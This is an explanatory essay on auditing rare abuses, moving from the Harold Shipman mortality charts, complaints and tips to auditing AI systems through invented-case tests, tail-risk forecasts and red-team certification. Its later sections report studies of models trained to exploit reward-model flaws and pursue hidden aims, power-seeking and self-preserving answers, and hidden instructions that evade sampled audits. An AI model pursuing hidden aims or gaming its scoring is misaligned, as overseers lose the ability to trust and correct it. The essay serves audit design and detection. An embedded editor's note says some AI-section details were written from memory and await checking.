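The best-known case for this kind of monitoring is that of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients, mostly older women. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Police arrested him in 1998.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a sequential test to deaths between 1979 and 1997 among Harold Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the source of the data and the death rate used for comparison. It could also have raised an alarm about children's heart surgery in Bristol after a national register of results came out in 1991, and it showed no significant deviation for a team of heart surgeons in London.

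According to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004), an alarm at the end of 1985 would have come just before Shipman killed his 65th victim, so most of the people he murdered could have lived. An alarm in 1997, the other possible date, would have come only a year before his arrest. Whoever sets up such a system has to choose the comparison in advance, without knowing which one would raise the alarm sooner.

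Spiegelhalter and Best stress that Shipman was detectable in 1985 "only theoretically", because data on the death rates of individual family doctors were not available. They also point out that England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors. A threshold that gives an acceptable risk of a false alarm for one doctor may produce hundreds of false alarms when applied to all of them.

The inquiry commissioned researchers at Imperial College London to find out how many. Their pilot study, *Following Shipman* (2003), used annual deaths from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 family doctors in five health authorities. Thirty-three doctors, including Shipman, triggered an alarm at a threshold designed to have a 97 percent chance of successful detection and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Spiegelhalter and Best show charts from the same project in which another setting flagged only 12 doctors, again including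 Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

If doctors elsewhere triggered alarms at the same rates, a national system would have flagged about 320 to 880 of them over those seven years. Investigating that many doctors is feasible, but nearly all of them would be innocent, and a murder inquiry can do an innocent doctor great harm. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

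The false alarms came largely from differences between patients that the data did not capture. Even after the researchers adjusted for age, death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors. The researchers allowed for this by assuming more variation than chance alone would produce, which reduces false alarms but also makes a murderer harder to detect.

According to evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, the chart with 12 alarms would have flagged Shipman an estimated 18 months before anyone raised concerns, but the alarm alone would not have shown that he was a murderer.

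England has since used CUSUM charts to send alert letters to hospitals with unexpectedly high death rates. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, these charts give the best chance of detecting a real change for a given rate of false alarms, but about one alert in five could still be due to chance. Death rates fell after alerts, but mostly before hospitals would have had time to receive the letter and make changes, so it was hard to tell whether the system had any effect. An auditor who investigates an official after a bad run should likewise expect the official's figures to improve somewhat even if the investigation has no effect, because part of the bad run was probably bad luck.

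Shipman killed so many of his patients that their total number of deaths rose noticeably. A family doctor also can't easily keep a death off the record. A permit official with ten victims among 5,000 decisions has less effect on the totals and more control over how the records describe what he did.

### Complaints from victims

Victims know things about their own cases that aren't in the file. A shopkeeper may know that the inspector who closed her shop is her former business partner. If each of the ten victims has a 10 percent chance of complaining, independently of the others, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. That is 13 times the detection probability of the plain random sample, and the auditor doesn't have to choose any files.

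The auditor still has to distinguish complaints about abuses from complaints about ordinary errors. If one in ten people affected by ordinary errors also complains, the auditor will receive around 1,000 complaints about errors and, on average, one about an abuse. The auditor can read all of them with a fifth of the budget and spend the other 4,000 reviews on decisions flagged by the screen. If the screen works, the chance of finding at least one abuse is still 99 percent. If the official designed all ten abuses to pass the screen, the chance is 65 percent instead of zero.

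Unfounded complaints make this harder. If 1 percent of the people whom the authority treated correctly also complain, they add about 9,900 complaints, twice the budget. The auditor then has to sort complaints before reading the files, and may not read the file of a victim who cannot explain clearly what happened.

Even so, many inspectors rely heavily on complaints. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. It found that public inspections seem more likely to begin with a complaint or a rule about risk than to cover everyone, because regulators have limited capacity.

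### Why covert abuse defeats complaints

Victims complain only if they know that an official made a decision about them, suspect that it was abusive, and believe that complaining is safe and worth the trouble. For example, if a victim has a 50 percent chance of knowing about the decision, a 40 percent chance of then suspecting abuse and a 50 percent chance of then being willing to complain, the chance of a complaint is 10 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5).

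If the abuse is secret and only 5 percent of victims learn of the decision, the chance that a given victim complains falls to 1 percent, and the chance of at least one complaint from ten victims is 9.6 percent. People usually never find out that an official has read their messages without permission. An applicant may know that the authority refused her permit but believe an official who falsely tells her that a page was missing. Shipman's victims could not complain, and their families had little reason to suspect him. Spiegelhalter and Best describe an 81-year-old patient whose relatives found her dead on her sofa in January 1986. The inquiry concluded 16 years later that Shipman must have killed her.

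The 65 percent figure also assumes that each victim decides separately whether to complain. If the official threatens all ten, or if everyone knows that complaints go to his cousin, they may all stay silent for the same reason. An authority can raise the chance of a complaint by telling people about decisions that affect them, after a delay if necessary, and by sending complaints to somebody outside the official's office.

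### Tips from colleagues

Colleagues can sometimes report an abuse that its victim knows nothing about. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their employers. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, internal audits 15 percent, reviews by managers 13 percent, automated monitoring 3 percent and external audits 2 percent. Employees provided 55 percent of the tips and customers 21 percent.

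The figure for external audits is striking because outside auditors checked the financial statements of 83 percent of the organisations. But those audits have purposes besides finding fraud, and an auditor who had been looking for it might have found more.

The way ACFE collected its cases limits the conclusions they can support. It asked fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Small, unsolved and undetected frauds are therefore missing or underrepresented. The respondents also volunteered, and only 2 percent of them were external auditors, which may be one reason so few of the cases came from external audits.

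ACFE's 43 percent is the share of detected frauds that tips exposed, not the chance that a tip will expose a given fraud. If organisations suffer 1,000 frauds and detect 100 of them, 43 through tips, then tips have exposed 4.3 percent of all frauds. ACFE's data would look the same if organisations had detected nearly all their frauds.

The survey is also about a different kind of wrongdoing, fraud committed for personal gain against employers, who can look for the lost money in their accounts. An official who persecutes a critic may not cost his employer any money, and his colleagues may even approve.

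ACFE reports that organisations with a hotline or similar channel lost a median of $100,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 for those without one, and discovered frauds after 11 months instead of 17. Organisations that set up hotlines probably take other precautions too, so the hotline may account for only part of the difference. Among whistleblowers who told somebody directly instead of using a formal channel, 32 percent told their immediate supervisor. That can be dangerous when the supervisor is the abuser. In ACFE's data, managers committed 41 percent of the frauds and owners or executives another 16 percent.

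Ten abuses may also be less likely to produce a tip from an insider than a complaint from a victim. If one clerk prepares all ten orders and has a 10 percent chance of reporting them, the chance of a tip is 10 percent, compared with a 65 percent chance of at least one complaint if ten victims each independently have a 10 percent chance of complaining. But the clerk's tip can identify all ten cases at once.

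### Estimating the cases nobody found

The overlap between two readers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed, and the same calculation works for complaints and screening. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marks turn up in the next. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of abuses on the two lists and m is the number on both.

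This works only if the two methods are independent, meaning that an abuse on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. That is rarely true of abuses. A clumsy official leaves contradictions in the file and also makes his victim suspicious, so both methods tend to find the same cases. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are 40 abuses, 20 clumsy and 20 skilful, and each method finds 60 percent of the clumsy ones and 10 percent of the skilful ones. Each list then contains about 14 abuses, with 7.4 on both, and the formula gives a total of about 26. That is a third too low, even though the two methods are independent within each group.

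The estimate can also be too high if the lists overlap too little. This can happen because secret abuses may leave traces in a computer log but produce no complaints, while open harassment may produce complaints but leave no irregularities in the paperwork.

Reviewers also inflate the overlap if they look harder at a flagged file because its subject has complained. As with two readers, they can avoid this by recording their judgement of the file before they see the complaint.

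Ten abuses a year are in any case too few for a useful estimate. Reviewing half the flags finds about four of them and complaints reveal about one, and in two years out of three no abuse is on both lists. The formula then divides by zero. A common correction avoids this by adding one to each number and subtracting one from the result:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If reviewers find four abuses and a complaint reveals a different one, the estimated total is nine. If the complaint is instead about one of the four that reviewers found, the estimate drops to four, and the auditor would appear to have found every abuse when six are still undiscovered.

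## Auditing decisions made by an AI system

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), distinguishes low-stakes settings from high-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so people can notice mistakes and correct the system before the harm adds up. An auditor then needs to check only average performance, which sampling can measure. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can be catastrophic even if average performance is good. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* similarly says that testing AI models before release is much less useful if one failure could be catastrophic.

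The same system can be in both the low-stakes and high-stakes settings. If the authority in the running example hands its million decisions to an AI system, the 10,000 ordinary errors are a low-stakes problem and the ten abuses are a high-stakes one.

### Testing software on invented cases

An auditor of human officials can review only the decisions they made, but an auditor of an AI system can also test it on invented cases. For example, the auditor can submit the same licence application twice, once under a shopkeeper's name and once under a stranger's, and see whether the decision changes.

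Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the software to refuse ten named people among the 200,000 the authority deals with. If the auditor submits 5,000 invented applications, each in a different person's name, each of the ten has a 2.5 percent chance of being included. The chance of detecting the instruction is then 22 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for a sample of 5,000 real decisions. Because a computer can compare the answers, the auditor doesn't need a person to review each test and could try all 200,000 names.

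The auditor can also rerun all the year's decisions on a sealed copy of the software. If an official has overruled the software by hand in ten cases, the copy will give a different answer in those ten. This test is less conclusive when the software is a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time. If 1 percent of a million answers change by chance, the auditor has to find the ten cases among 10,000 false alarms.

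A single software fault can affect every decision. An official who misreads a rule gets at most 5,000 decisions wrong a year, but software that misapplies it can get all one million wrong. Sampling easily catches faults this widespread, but it is no better at finding an instruction aimed at ten people, which is as rare as it was when officials made the decisions. There may also no longer be a clerk who prepares the orders and could report them.

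Tests on invented cases also leave out part of the real system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service software on simulated conversations, in batches of 100 that take less than ten minutes. It reports that the tests caught failures before they reached customers. But the bank replaces any tool that would change a customer's records with an imitation, so the tests do not cover what happens in the systems behind those tools.

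Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes identifying details from past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and audits the result. Developers can then publish the rate of misbehaviour they expect and compare it with the rate users encounter. The method is hardest to apply when the model uses outside tools, because the tester may have to reconstruct the tools' earlier state. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's deployment simulation also measures behaviour less precisely when it is rare enough, which is the usual weakness of sampling.

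### Adaptive search for failures

Testers rarely follow a fixed plan. They try a few cases, notice a weakness and look for more like it. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it violates the assumption of standard statistical tests that the plan was fixed in advance. An auditor who checks the results after every case and stops as soon as they look significant will eventually report a fault in a sound system.

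Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that stays valid however the auditor picks the cases and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor first sets a minimum accuracy q and a minimum group size. A failure mode is any group of cases at least that large in which the system's average accuracy is below q. The auditor then bets against the system, starting with one unit of imaginary money. Before each test, the auditor picks a group and draws a case from it. The result multiplies the money by

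(probability of the result if accuracy is q − δ) / (probability of the result if accuracy is q)

where δ is how far below the minimum the auditor suspects the accuracy to be.

Suppose the minimum is 85 percent and the auditor bets on 60 percent. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the true accuracy is 85 percent, the bet breaks even on average, since 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1. If it is higher, the auditor loses on average. So if the system has no failure mode, the money has at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing twentyfold, and an auditor who reports a failure mode when it does runs at most that risk of a false alarm. Four wrong answers in a row at the start are enough. If accuracy in the group really is 60 percent, growing the money twentyfold takes about 16 cases at the average rate of growth.

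Zhou and colleagues improve the bet by letting the auditor estimate the group's accuracy from earlier results instead of fixing δ in advance. They also let the auditor divide the money among bets that start at different times, because finding a weak group may take a while.

A second, opposite bet tests the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set number of cases (40 in the main experiments). The bet grows if the auditor keeps drawing from groups that turn out to be sound, and the system passes when it reaches 20 units. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this claim can do better than chance before the set number of cases is complete.

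The first test of the method used 448 difficult science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. In some versions, the simulated system was weak in chemistry. An auditor who already knew this could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. Without that knowledge, a program that learned from each result found the weakness far more often than auditors with fixed plans, who frequently passed the flawed system.

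The second experiment used a real system that extracts information such as housing problems and drug use from hospital notes. Its output was compared with human annotations for 81 notes in 28 categories, 2,268 comparisons in all. The output matched the annotations 88 percent of the time, above the 83 percent minimum, but the match rate fell below the minimum in 11 categories and was only 58 percent in the worst. The learning auditor was not given the results for each category, but it learned to test the weak ones much more often. The best version of the bet again detected failures most often and needed the fewest cases.

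### Where adaptive search fails

In both experiments, a failure mode had to cover at least 5 percent of cases, which is 50,000 decisions in the running example. Even if all ten abuses fell in a group of that size, they would lower its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

Lowering the minimum size doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor tested the group of ten victims, the first few refusals would expose the instruction. But the auditor would have to pick that group out of all the possible groups of ten people, and the results for everyone else wouldn't help find it. A learning auditor does well when similar cases fail together, as chemistry questions do, because each failure helps it find others.

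The conclusion also depends on the cases audited. If the auditor has to invent them, they may not be representative of real ones, and Zhou and colleagues advise saying that the result applies to the invented population. They also warn against calling a system sound when a weak auditor has passed it.

Searching existing results can also mislead, because an auditor who compares many possible patterns of failure will find some that arose by chance, as Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) note in *Measurement Under Selection*. Their procedure shuffles the labels that define each pattern to measure how large a difference chance alone can produce, then checks the patterns that exceed it on cases not yet used. In a test with 160 questions, a model erred on 65 percent of those that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5 percent of the rest, and the procedure confirmed this pattern.

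The procedure mostly missed smaller differences. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 cases, it confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10 percent of the time. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80 percent only when the difference was at least 36 points. Repantis and colleagues therefore say that finding no pattern in two public sets of questions did not rule out moderate patterns.

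### Extrapolating from near-failures

An auditor may want to know the rate of a failure too rare to appear in any test. Jones and colleagues use 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be. They start from each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that submitting it once produces the harmful behaviour. A query with a p of 0.001 produces harmless answers 999 times out of 1,000, so it usually looks safe in a single test.

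They convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so a line through the top ten can be extended. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.01 percent and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.1 percent. The natural logarithms, without their minus signs, are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. The rest of the table comes from multiplying the logarithm by 0.75 again at each step.

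| Number of queries | Forecast p of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Many low-risk queries may together pose more danger than the worst single query, because the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when the chance for each query is low. If each of the million decisions made in a year had a one-in-100,000 chance of being an abuse, the system would produce ten abuses a year on average, although no single decision would look dangerous.

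Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Across all their settings, 72 percent of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth, but the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line through the top ten scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

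A second experiment examined whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under some of the 100,000 sets of background instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have yet made the bad answer the more likely one, but in those cases the error rose to 14 points, a small improvement on the simpler method's 18.

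### Later tests of rare-failure estimates

In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this broader probability that needs fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This is importance sampling, which YouTube used to find offending videos. In the paper's tests, the method matched the results of plain repeated sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

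Checking a single answer per query can mislead. Researchers used plain sampling to test five small models on 313 harmful requests. When given each request once, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When given each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02 percent to 45 percent in the worst of 25 rewordings. An auditor who tests one wording of an application therefore learns little about how the system would respond to other wordings.

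Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than it may appear because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split left rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

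In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself to estimate its rare failures. For one small model, this took 30 times fewer samples than plain testing.

The method of Eshra and colleagues needs no access to the model's internals. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and generates variations with results at least as severe. It repeats this until results reach the target severity, then multiplies the shares kept in each round by the share of the last set that reaches the target. If a tenth are kept in each of two rounds and a fifth of the last set reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent. The researchers tested 12 models, including two leading commercial ones, and needed as few as 200 tests per estimate. But they looked only at excessively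 long or repetitive answers, and their prompts were artificial. They say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Where extrapolation fails

All these methods work only if failures come in degrees or have a measurable probability. A hidden instruction to refuse ten people may meet neither condition. The software refuses those ten every time and treats everyone else normally, so there are no near-failures to extrapolate from. If the auditor tests 1,000 of the 200,000 people, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the ten is among them. The forecast might then be accurate for the software's accidental refusals, but it would miss the deliberate ones.

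An adversary can also violate Jones and colleagues' assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even without an adversary, their forecasts may be unreliable, because they fit a line to only ten points and the test may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line holds. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but developers of popular models would have to extrapolate to billions of queries.

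### Auditing the people who build the system

Developers increasingly use AI to write AI systems, and may approve work they don't understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose auditing the developers' understanding. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. These people would have to explain the work without an AI system answering for them. If they failed, the developer would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the problem was fixed.

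Random selection suits this purpose because the danger is a widespread loss of understanding. The binomial formula behind the rule of three gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
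| 0.001% | about 69,000 | about 230,000 | about 460,000 |

The first three rows are from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last applies the same formula to one failure in 100,000, the rate of abuse in the running example. The binomial formula overestimates the number of audits needed when samples are large. If there were exactly ten failures in a million items, about 369,000 audits would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, but at 90 minutes each they would take more than 550,000 hours of meetings. Bodkin and colleagues recommend relying more on signs of risk when failures are rarer.

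Comprehension audits may also help against a hidden instruction, because developers who have to explain every part of their work are more likely to notice a part that none of them can account for. But the proposal requires only that at least one person can explain each important aspect. If that person planted the instruction, they may give a plausible but false explanation.

### Looking inside the model

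A model may misbehave only under a rare condition that ordinary tests never include. An auditor who can examine its weights or training data may find evidence of this without reproducing the condition. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that when a failure is too rare to sample, studying a model's internals is more promising than testing it from outside. It adds that such failures can become much more common when the model's circumstances change. The experiments used models with one to four layers, far smaller than commercial models.

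*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether people could find a hidden aim in a language model. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate. Three teams found the aim by interpreting the model's internal calculations, searching its training data and testing its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model queries and did not find the aim.

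Three successes in four attempts is promising, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 percent. Only one team worked from outside, so its failure could also be due to lack of skill or bad luck. The teams knew the exercise contained something to find, so their success is little evidence of how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model. Researchers had also planted the aim by a method that left traces in the training data, which someone hiding an instruction would try to avoid.

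Human auditors are slow and expensive, so Anthropic later had AI agents attempt the same exercise. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent identified the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent.

If an inspection were that likely to find the hidden instruction in the running example, it would do far better than a plain random sample, which has a 4.9 percent chance of finding it. Its chance of success would also depend much less on the number of victims, because an inspection examines the software that decides every case. But an instruction that affects only one person may leave fainter traces than the aim in these experiments, so an auditor would have to measure the success rate on such instructions before relying on inspection.

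This editor's note should be removed before publication. The accounts of Christiano's distinction, the work of Marks and colleagues, and Anthropic's auditing agents were written from memory because the supplied pages do not cover them, so their details and figures need checking. Newer audits of model internals still need to be added.

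## What can be claimed when an audit finds nothing

When there are only a handful of abuses, a sampled audit will usually find none. If the authority in the running example committed ten, a plain random sample of 5,000 decisions would include none of them in 95 years out of 100, and an authority that committed no abuses would get the same result every year. An auditor who reports "no abuse found" therefore also has to say how much abuse that result rules out.

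### The upper bound

If s random reviews turn up no abuse, the auditor can report with 95 percent confidence that the rate of abuse is below about 3/s, a result known as the rule of three. For 5,000 reviews, that limit is 0.06 percent, which still allows up to about 600 abuses among a million decisions.

The 95 percent describes how often the method works. If there were 600 abuses, only about 5 percent of samples would be clean. The 95 percent is not the probability that the true number of abuses is below 600, and 600 is not an estimate of that number.

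Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. When a study reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If the audit's reviewers recognise only half of the abuses they read, the bound doubles to about 1,200.

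When a sample is stratified, the auditor needs a separate bound for each stratum. The mixed design puts 4,000 reviews in the high-risk stratum and 1,000 elsewhere. If it finds no abuses, the auditor can rule out 14 or more in the high-risk stratum and about 2,900 or more outside it, each with 95 percent confidence. The bound for the whole authority is also about 2,900, since all the abuses might be outside the high-risk stratum. This bound is nearly five times the one from a plain random sample, even though the mixed design is far more likely to catch the ten abuses in the running example.

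### Adding prior belief

The upper bound ignores everything the auditor knew beforehand. Bayes' rule combines that knowledge with the audit result:

odds after the audit = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the abuses exist, divided by its probability if they don't. An honest authority always gets a clean audit, provided the auditor investigates every suspicion until it is confirmed or dismissed. The denominator is then 1, and the likelihood ratio of a clean audit is

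1 − D

where D is the detection probability. An audit with no chance of finding the abuses has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. An audit certain to find them has a ratio of 0.

Suppose that before the audit there is a 10 percent probability that an official is running a campaign of ten abuses, and a 90 percent probability that there are none. The odds of a campaign are 1 to 9, or 0.111. A clean random sample multiplies these odds by 0.951, which lowers the probability from 10 to 9.6 percent. The mixed design has an 83 percent probability of detecting the campaign, so a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.167 and lowers the probability from 10 to 1.8 percent.

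| Probability of a campaign before the audit | After a clean random sample | After a clean mixed design | After a clean mixed design, if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.17% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 14.3% | 30.1% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 60.1% | 79.5% |

People will disagree about which row to start from. The authority's director may choose the first, and a journalist who was refused a permit by the authority may choose the last. If the auditor publishes the detection probability, both can do the calculation, and the auditor doesn't have to settle their disagreement.

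The third column assumes that eight of the ten abuses are in the stratum. If there is an even chance that the official has moved them all out, the average likelihood ratio is 0.58, and a clean audit lowers a 10 percent probability only to 6.0 percent. If the suspected campaign is instead a single abuse inside the stratum, a clean audit lowers the probability from 10 percent only to 8.2 percent.

Veterinary authorities similarly distinguish between showing that a disease is rare and showing that it is absent. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, calculates separate probabilities that fewer than 0.2 percent of herds are infected and that the country is free of the disease. For the second, it assumes that an infection would affect only 0.02 percent of herds, a level that is harder to detect.

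### Clean audits year after year

If the same campaign were to continue, each clean audit would reduce the odds that it exists by a further factor. A 10 percent probability falls to 6.3 percent after ten clean random samples, and to 0.3 percent after two clean results from the mixed design.

Repeated clean audits can raise confidence only up to a point, because a new official may start a campaign of abuse at any time. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of how Australia watches for polio, finds that confidence from repeated negative results stops rising once the risk of polio being newly introduced offsets what each further result adds.

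Suppose a campaign has a 2 percent chance of starting each year and continues until the auditor finds it. A clean random sample lowers the probability of a campaign from 10 to 9.6 percent, but the next year's risk raises it to 11.4 percent. If every audit stays clean, the probability just before each one approaches p/D, where p is the yearly chance of a new campaign and D is the chance that an audit detects an existing one. For the random sample, this is 0.02/0.049, or about 41 percent. For the mixed design, it is 2.4 percent. The probability of a campaign can therefore rise during a long run of clean random samples, because they are too unlikely to detect a campaign to offset the risk of new ones.

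### Clean tests of AI models

Developers of AI models face the same problem when they run red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without any harmful answers should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares a harm rate that would be too high, p_u, with an acceptable one, p_s. For n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

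[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the high rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, an audit of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to find nothing at the high rate as at the acceptable one. After finding nothing, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the high one from 50 to 44 percent.

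Kaur also calculates what the paper calls the false-certification probability, the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answer in the test:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
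| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 36.8% |

The 95.1 percent in the last row matches the running example. A false certification figure of 59.4 percent means that a model with the corresponding harm rate passes the audit 59.4 percent of the time. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is a different quantity, because it also depends on the prior probability that the model is dangerous.

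To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, the tester needs about

n = −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

prompts, where r is p_s divided by p_u. With r at one half, reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts if the high rate is one in 100, but 46,049 if it is one in 10,000. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones. If 100,000 independent tests are the most anyone can afford, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the high rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

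A clean audit is slightly stronger evidence when the auditor is looking for targeted abuse, because the acceptable number of abuses is zero. With p_s at zero, the likelihood ratio equals the false-certification probability, so the same 520 clean prompts would give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77. In the running example, 100,000 clean reviews would reduce the odds of ten abuses to about a third of their previous value, but that is 20 times the budget.

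The difference also affects Kaur's most surprising result, that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single failure. When the high rate is set at one in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. But both runs favour the acceptable rate, because the high rate would produce about five harmful answers on average and the acceptable rate between two and three. The comparison therefore doesn't help an auditor who considers even one confirmed abuse too many.

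Kaur sets the required likelihood ratio by comparing the harm of missing a danger with the harm of an unnecessary delay. If the first is L times the second, the odds of danger after the test should be no higher than 1/L. If missing the campaign in the running example is 100 times as bad as investigating an honest authority further, and the prior probability is 10 percent, the likelihood ratio must be 0.09 or lower. The mixed design gives 0.167, and even putting all 5,000 reviews in the stratum gives 0.10. Both exceed 0.09, so the auditor should keep investigating even if either audit finds nothing.

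### Clustered cases

These formulas treat every test as independent, but many prompts in a benchmark are rewordings of one another. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest, so each additional rewording adds little information. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With ten prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

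Kaur warns that putting this smaller number into the earlier formulas gives only a rough approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between clusters. For a harm rate of one in 1,000, the false-certification probability rises from 59 to 76 percent under the rough method, but to about 70 percent under the beta-binomial model.

An auditor who reads complete files has the same problem. Suppose 5,000 reviews cover 1,000 people with five decisions each. If an abuser always targets all five of a victim's decisions, the correlation within each file is 1 and the effective sample size is 1,000. Even after a clean result, there could still be up to about 600 victims among 200,000 people, or 3,000 abusive decisions.

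Reports need to state the unit they count, as one of Kaur's examples shows. Anthropic reported that for four of 328 prompts, its Claude 2 model gave at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were worse. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a worse response, but not the share of responses that are worse.

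### Kaur's reporting template and its limits

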